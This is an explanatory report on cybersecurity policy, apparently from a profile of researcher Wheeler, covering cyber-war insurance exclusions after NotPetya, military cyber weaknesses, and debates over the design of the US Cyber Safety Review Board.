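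This happened, for a time, to the drug company Merck. NotPetya stopped its operations for two weeks, and Merck put the damage at more than $1.4 billion. According to Insurance Journal's *Russian Invasion of Ukraine, Cyberattacks, and War Exclusions in P/C Policies* (2022), Merck's nearly three dozen insurers rejected its claim under an exclusion for "hostile" or "warlike" action. In January 2022 a New Jersey court ruled for Merck, holding that "warlike" had its ordinary meaning, "like war". An appeals court agreed in 2023. Forrester's *When Cyber Insurance Meets Cyber War, Coverage Becomes Conditional* reports that Merck settled for $1.4 billion and the food company Mondelez, another NotPetya victim, for $100 million, but those figures match the losses the two companies claimed, and the settlement terms are confidential.

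Wheeler's definition of cyberwarfare would not have helped Merck. NotPetya destroyed computers on a huge scale and disrupted hospitals, so it fits her definition far better than SolarWinds does, and an insurer could have quoted her to argue that the attack was an act of war. There is no real contradiction, because no single definition of war will suit every purpose. She was writing about how one government should respond to another, while a court reading a contract has to ask what the customer thought the words meant.

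Insurers drew the same lesson and rewrote their contracts. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies, including attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The exclusion applies whether or not anyone calls the attack a war. LaMorte and Gold (2022), in *Insurance Companies Move to Expand Scope of War Exclusions*, pointed out that businesses were already struggling to find adequate cover. Premiums had risen by 110% in the first quarter of that year.

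Attribution is also a problem here, but it may help the victim, because an insurer that wants to use the exclusion has to show that a state was behind the attack. Wilson Elser's *Law360 Quotes Meer on Cyber War Exclusion Uncertainty and Coverage Challenges* (2026) reports that Jonathan Meer, a lawyer at the firm, raised this difficulty from the insurers' side in March 2026, when the war with Iran had revived the question.

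### Hacked drones and late supplies

Wheeler is much more willing to talk about cyberwar when armies are already fighting. In *Hacked drones and busted logistics are the cyber future of warfare*, published by Brookings, Schneier and Wheeler (2021) argued that armed forces had put their effort into attacking other people's computers and neglected their own. They compared this to buying the best guns in the world and keeping them in an unlocked armoury.

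Wheeler and Schneier argue that weapons and military supply systems have many of the same flaws as civilian products because they contain many of the same chips and much of the same code. At a US Transportation Command conference in 2017, Schneier had learned that the command's logistics systems were mostly unclassified and on the internet, which may be necessary for dealing with civilian carriers such as FedEx. He and Wheeler expected an enemy to hijack drones in mid-air and send ships to the wrong place. They expected much of the damage to be more mundane, with tanks that would not start, supplies that came late, and self-driving trucks that rolled off the road and were left to rust.

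Schneier and Wheeler's best evidence came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It reported in 2018 that military testers routinely found critical flaws in weapons under development, and that the officials in charge dismissed some of the results as unrealistic. In 2021 it found that three of the five weapons programmes it examined had left cybersecurity requirements out of their contracts. Schneier and Wheeler presented this as a rise in compliance from 0% to 40% in three years. That is a poor use of the figures, because 40% means two programmes out of five, far too few to show a trend across the whole Pentagon.

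One of their examples is also slightly off topic. Russia disrupted a large NATO exercise in 2018 by jamming GPS, but jamming drowns out a radio signal and does not require hacking a computer. Israel's 2007 air raid on a Syrian nuclear reactor fits better, since a cyberattack is believed to have blanked the Syrian radar screens first.

They proposed that armed forces stop buying insecure equipment, even if secure equipment costs a lot more, and rehearse for failure. In the war games they proposed, essential systems would break down at random, and players would need backup plans that did not depend on those systems. They also wanted civilians present to challenge military habits of thought.

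Wheeler had already offered to be one of those civilians. In 2020 she and the security researcher Amy Ertan published an article called "NATO, We Want To Go To War With You". Late that year, at a briefing after a NATO cyber exercise, she asked how independent researchers could volunteer to test the alliance's cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which its incident responders train. The answer was that civilians would be a "welcome thought experiment" in discussion exercises. NATO had not considered actually letting them in. It has obvious security reasons for caution, but companies already pay outside testers because they might find flaws before an enemy does.

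Schneier and Wheeler concluded that "the future of war is cyberwar". The war in Ukraine has partly supported this prediction. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems in the first hours of the full-scale invasion in 2022, and both sides have since brought down large numbers of drones electronically, mostly by jamming. But missiles, artillery and drones carrying explosives have done most of the damage, and cyberattacks have played a smaller part than many experts expected.

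### AI: a research field, but few stated views

Wheeler's biography now calls her an "AI researcher specializing in natural language processing", a fairly new description. The Belfer Center's announcement for her *AI Cyber Lunch* talk at Harvard in February 2024 called her a security executive and social scientist. By June 2025, the security training company SANS was introducing her as an AI researcher on its podcast. The label probably refers to her doctoral work at Oxford, which includes machine learning and language processing. Her Oxford Internet Institute page gives no thesis topic, so it is unclear what she is using these methods to study.

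Her public statements on AI are harder to find. The Harvard talk was called "The Future of AI in Cybersecurity", but the announcement does not outline her argument. SANS's summary of the podcast covers cyberwar's harm to civilians and the slowness of the law, but not AI. In May 2026 she was a featured keynote speaker at CyCon, the NATO-sponsored conference in Estonia. Saar, in *A Welcome from the Director*, names AI as one of the challenges behind that year's theme but gives no topic for Wheeler's speech. When SecurityWeek asked her in 2026 what worried her most about cybersecurity, she cited the lack of reliable facts and statistics. She has no documented position on AI alignment or on catastrophic risks from AI.

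## How does she think the United States should learn from cyber incidents?

Wheeler thinks the United States should investigate major cyber incidents the way it investigates plane crashes. Her model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that finds out why accidents happened and recommends changes but has no power to regulate. In May 2021, after the SolarWinds breach, President Biden ordered the creation of a rough equivalent for cyber incidents, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB). Wheeler supports the idea of the board but has criticised much of its design.

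### How a crash investigation works

*Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021) explains how the NTSB investigates crashes. The agency names organisations with relevant knowledge as "parties" to the investigation. They might include the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union. Each party sends technical people to help reconstruct what happened. The NTSB bars lawyers and insurance investigators. Once it has the facts, its own staff analyse them and write the report without the parties, although a party may submit recommendations.

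The agency can subpoena documents and compel witnesses to testify, but people in aviation usually cooperate anyway. Its investigators look for several contributing factors, since an aircraft has so many backups that one fault rarely brings it down. They also examine whether the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, wrote and enforced good rules, which would be hard to do if they worked for the FAA.

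Cyber incidents rarely get this treatment. A company that finds an intruder usually wants to remove him and get back to work. It often hires investigators through its lawyers, hoping to keep their findings out of court, and nobody involved has much reason to investigate thoroughly. The firms that do this work also need to keep their customers happy, and DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) cites this conflict as a reason not to leave investigations to the private sector.

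Even an excellent private investigation can leave questions unanswered. In 2020 the security company FireEye investigated a failed attempt to register a new device for multifactor login, assigned more than 100 employees to the case, and uncovered the SolarWinds campaign. But it did not explain publicly why its other security tools had missed the intruders.

What companies publish about cyber incidents tends to disappear when they redesign their websites. Wheeler told the Senate in 2024 that the cybersecurity community has "an oral tradition, at best". In *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, she and Adam Shostack proposed that the board study old attacks as well as new ones. Studying old attacks would avoid many of the difficulties of investigating a live case and give the board's staff practice.

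### The 2021 workshop

The first recorded call for an NTSB for computers dates from 1991, but few people had worked out how one would operate. In spring 2021, the Belfer Center brought together more than 70 experts to try to work this out, meeting online over four months. Shostack and Rob Knake led the project, and Wheeler joined them to write the report, which contains 24 findings and more than 50 research questions. The three took sole responsibility for the report, so it does not represent a consensus of the experts.

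Knake and colleagues concluded that companies would probably not cooperate fully unless the law required it. They also wanted investigators to name the security products that had failed, which the industry is reluctant to do.

The report's most useful advice was to ask "why" repeatedly after an incident. Security professionals tend to look for the one thing that went wrong, and often for one person to blame. Suppose a programmer writes a line of code that lets an attacker overwrite a computer's memory. The mistake was easy to make because the standard function for copying text is hard to use safely, and people still use that function because it appears in an enormous amount of old code. That problem affects every programmer in the company, and firing the one who wrote the line would not fix it. Someone who processes invoices, meanwhile, has to open documents from strangers all day. If one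 of them contains malware, the investigator should ask whether the employer had provided a safe way to open it.

A cyber board would also have to choose which incidents to investigate. Plane crashes are conspicuous and fairly rare, whereas European authorities received 41,502 reports of data breaches in the second half of 2018 alone. The report suggests a threshold of $20 million in losses, which would lead to roughly 50 investigations in five years. For smaller events, it recommends a separate system for reporting near misses, in which at least one defence worked, because companies are more willing to discuss attacks they stopped. NASA runs such a system for aviation and receives about 100,000 confidential reports a year.

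The workshop left some large questions open. Its lawyers wanted to establish who was at fault, while its engineers wanted to learn from mistakes, and nobody proposed a system that would do both. Participants disagreed about how much a board should publish. It was also unclear how the party system would work for SolarWinds, in which hackers broke into about nine federal agencies and 100 companies.

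Some senior people in the industry doubted that a board was needed, because they thought everyone already knew why breaches happen and how to prevent them. But another participant, who had been an expert witness in a lawsuit over a well-known breach, said that a peer-reviewed paper had got the cause wrong. The true facts were not public. If researchers can get a famous case wrong, people in the industry probably know less about breaches than they think.

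### A handbook for other boards

A year later, Ontiveros, Wheeler and Shostack turned these discussions into a handbook, *How to Stand Up a Major Cyber Incident Investigations Board* (2022), for any organisation that might want its own board, such as a city, a hospital or a university. Shostack writes in *Lesson-learning workstream* that they took the name from earlier work by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, to avoid confusion with the CSRB.

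The handbook divides an investigation into three stages: the opening, a technical team's investigation and the board's review of the results. The final report gives the sequence of events, the contributing factors and recommendations. The handbook explains the trade-offs at each step and allows for the likelihood that readers will first open it during a crisis. Ontiveros's abstract for a talk on the project, *No one is entitled to their own facts except in cybersecurity*, mentions a "Crisis Sheet" for such readers. It also lists the basic facts that a report should put beyond dispute, including which technology the attackers exploited, whom they harmed and roughly what the attack cost.

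A city could follow this without waiting for Congress. But a voluntary board depends on victims cooperating, and the 2021 report warned that they often wouldn't.

### "Do not fly into the ground"

The federal board finally started work in February 2022. That month Wheeler, Shostack and Bellovin published "Ten Questions We Hope the Cyber Safety Review Board Answers" in Lawfare. Biden had told the board to begin with SolarWinds, but it instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a free logging program that many other products use. Its second report, in 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of young hackers who had broken into several large companies.

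On 17 January 2024 Wheeler testified about the board to the Senate's homeland security committee. In *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board*, she asked for a full-time, independent, non-partisan board with clear support from Congress. She wanted it to have more than five staff, including technical people who could work alongside an organisation that had been attacked. Industry would take part in a "helpful but constrained way". The board would have subpoena power but rarely use it, and it would not handle classified information.

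She illustrated the problem with the existing reports by imagining a CSRB report on the 1935 TWA crash in Missouri that killed Senator Bronson Cutting. The board, she said, might have concluded that the pilot flew into the ground and that pilots should not do that again. That would be true, but it only names the last thing that happened. An explanation would cover the events that led up to the crash. Wheeler listed faulty quality control on navigational instruments, a lack of relevant weather information and guidelines that allowed too little fuel, all problems that someone can fix before the next flight.

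The aftermath of the real crash also supports her case for independence. The Bureau of Air Commerce investigated the accident even though it regulated airlines and ran the radio beacons that pilots steered by. A Senate committee then blamed the bureau. In 1938 Congress set up a separate Air Safety Board.

Wheeler told the senators that the CSRB's two reports amounted to advice to "patch stuff and use better multifactor authentication", which everyone in her field already knew. This was a little unfair, since the Log4j report, for example, also recommended more help for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. But she was right that small businesses, such as Red Queen's customers, need to know which advice to follow first.

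Wheeler's example of a good report was a British investigation into the WannaCry ransomware, which disrupted hospitals across England in May 2017. She praised the report, which was published about six months after the attack. She credited it to the National Cyber Security Centre, but she was probably thinking of the one by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament. The auditors found that the health department had a plan for responding to a cyberattack but had never tested it locally, so it was not immediately clear who should lead when the attack came. That finding is more useful to a health service than another reminder to install updates.

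Wheeler also told the committee that she had changed her mind "a bit" about SolarWinds. She had thought the board was wrong to put it aside, but now saw Log4j as a sensible trial run, like the small test a hacker builds before attempting a full attack. She still wanted the board to take on harder cases, and complained that it seemed to pick only uncontroversial subjects whose solutions everyone understood.

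### Who should sit on the board?

All 15 members of the CSRB had other full-time jobs, in government or at technology companies. Wheeler said that if the NTSB worked that way, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer would investigate crashes.

Trey Herr, who directed the Atlantic Council's Cyber Statecraft Initiative, partly disagreed. According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' transcript, *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), he argued that a board with no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems it was investigating to be useful. He preferred a core of full-time members, joined by others who would step aside when a case involved their employer. John Miller, general counsel of the Information Technology Industry Council, which represented 80 large technology companies, said its members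 were divided. Some thought security companies had irreplaceable knowledge of attacks, while others feared that a competitor would use a seat on the board against them.

Senator Maggie Hassan asked Wheeler what safeguards she would want if the board's members kept their outside jobs. Wheeler said that anyone who could profit from an investigation of a competitor must withdraw from it, which she called "a bare minimum". She also said that the board needed more technologists.

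The NTSB's party system is a better answer to Herr than the one Wheeler gave. Boeing's engineers can explain a Boeing aircraft to the investigators without having a vote on the findings, so a board can get expert help without giving companies a seat. Wheeler seems to have something like this in mind when she proposes a limited role for industry.

Her case was weaker when she asked Congress to keep political appointees out. The president nominates all five NTSB board members. The board's protection comes from fixed terms, Senate confirmation and a limit on how many members can belong to one party.

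### Subpoenas and secrets

Wheeler did not want the existing board to have subpoena power, because a company executive could use it against a rival and an official could use it to regulate indirectly. She wanted Congress to make the board independent first. In arguing for the power, she recalled that a lawyer had once told her to "shut up" while she was trying to stop data leaking out of a company. She said the real answers are often about three layers deeper than what companies give the board.

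Miller called subpoena power premature. Congress had passed a law in 2022 requiring companies in critical industries to report major incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and the agency was still writing the rules. He wanted to see first what information those reports would provide. CISA also ran the board, and he feared that subpoenas would damage the agency's cooperative relationship with companies and put companies in the position of investigating their competitors.

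Herr replied that subpoenas are a normal tool of investigation and that the NTSB's are not tied to punishment. He compared an incident report to the label on a folder, and the board's work to the papers inside. This answers Miller's first point well. Wheeler's independent agency would largely address the other two, because it would sit outside CISA and have no company executives on it. Companies might still become more guarded, particularly if they expected their customers' lawyers to read the evidence. Miller wanted the law to keep material given to the board out of lawsuits and regulatory cases. The 2021 report also identified a need for some legal protection but could not determine how much.

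Wheeler's proposed ban on classified information is harder to defend. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked whether the board would need some, particularly on national defence. She replied that small businesses have no use for secrets when they are patching their computers weeks after an attack, and that foreign adversaries would know the facts by then anyway. She is right about the businesses, but the board may need secrets to find out what went wrong. In 2021 Wheeler and her co-authors had wanted the board to investigate, as part of its SolarWinds review, whether American intelligence agencies had detected the campaign and, if so, why their warning had not reached the people defending the networks. The board could not have answered that from public documents. Wheeler and her co-authors had also suggested putting sensitive findings in classified appendices.

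She argued more convincingly in her written testimony that nobody can check an analysis if the board leaves out some of the facts behind it. She proposed that agencies declassify what the board needed before handing it over. But an agency that had missed an attack would then decide how much of the evidence the board could see.

### Who would act on the advice?

Blumenthal also pointed out that the NTSB makes excellent recommendations that often go unimplemented. Herr said that the law at least requires the FAA to consider them, and suggested that Congress impose a similar requirement on two or three of the agencies that matter most for cybersecurity. He acknowledged that the board had a much wider audience than the NTSB, because no single agency regulates computers.

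Wheeler replied that regulating computers as strictly as aircraft might seem excessive now, but that the time was coming when "owning a computer is going to be as dangerous as owning an airplane". She wanted good procedures in place before anyone could do that much damage with one. This is a reason to act on the board's advice, but it does not settle who should enforce it. In her written testimony, which has the same gap, she warned that attacks like WannaCry would recur if the board "can't ground old file servers" in the way that the FAA can ground planes. The NTSB cannot ground planes either, so her comparison requires a regulator like the FAA as well as a board like the NTSB, but she did not propose such a regulator.

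Wheeler herself raised the other big difference from aviation: "The weather is not striving to make planes crash." When the NTSB suspects a deliberate act, it hands the lead to the FBI, but most of a cyber board's cases would be deliberate acts. Attackers may delete the evidence, and they can read the published report and change their methods. Knake and colleagues answered that many attackers keep using old flaws that already have a fix. WannaCry, for example, used a flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for two months earlier. An NTSB-style report would therefore probably do more good against ordinary criminals than against the Russian and Chinese intelligence services that Wheeler mentioned in her testimony.

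Artificial intelligence came up only briefly in this part of the debate. Herr said in his opening statement that the country was building systems of unprecedented complexity and would need the board to explain their failures. When Senator Jacky Rosen asked about AI, Wheeler said that defenders use it to sort through large numbers of alerts, while attackers use it to write more convincing phishing messages, including ones that seem to be written by native English speakers. She thought the board could help by reporting how each side had used AI in a particular incident.

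### The Microsoft report and the dismissals

In April 2024 the board published a much tougher report. Chinese hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret code the company's systems use to confirm that someone has logged in. They used it to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials, including the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had got the key.

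This is the best evidence against Wheeler's criticisms, because part-time members without subpoena power challenged Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies. The board's deputy chair, who worked for Google, recused herself. But Microsoft cooperated, and another company might not.

Wheeler and Bruce Schneier responded that summer in an article for Defense One. They thought the report was much better than the first two and liked its comparison of how Microsoft's competitors manage their keys. Their main complaint was that the board criticised Microsoft for keeping a key in use too long without saying how often anyone else should change theirs. They wanted the board to point out that no federal standard existed and to call for one. They also objected to the report's use of anonymous sources, and asked Congress to establish the board in law and give it subpoena power. They were less forgiving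 about SolarWinds than Wheeler had been in January, writing that the board had failed in its mission from the start by not investigating the hack.

Congress had not passed such a law when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Department of Homeland Security promptly dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the CSRB. The dismissals stopped the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into American telephone companies.

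Trump could easily empty the board because Biden had created it by executive order. The independent agency Wheeler wanted would have been harder to disrupt, but not immune. That May, Trump removed Alvin Brown, the vice chair of the NTSB, also an independent agency, before Brown's term ended.
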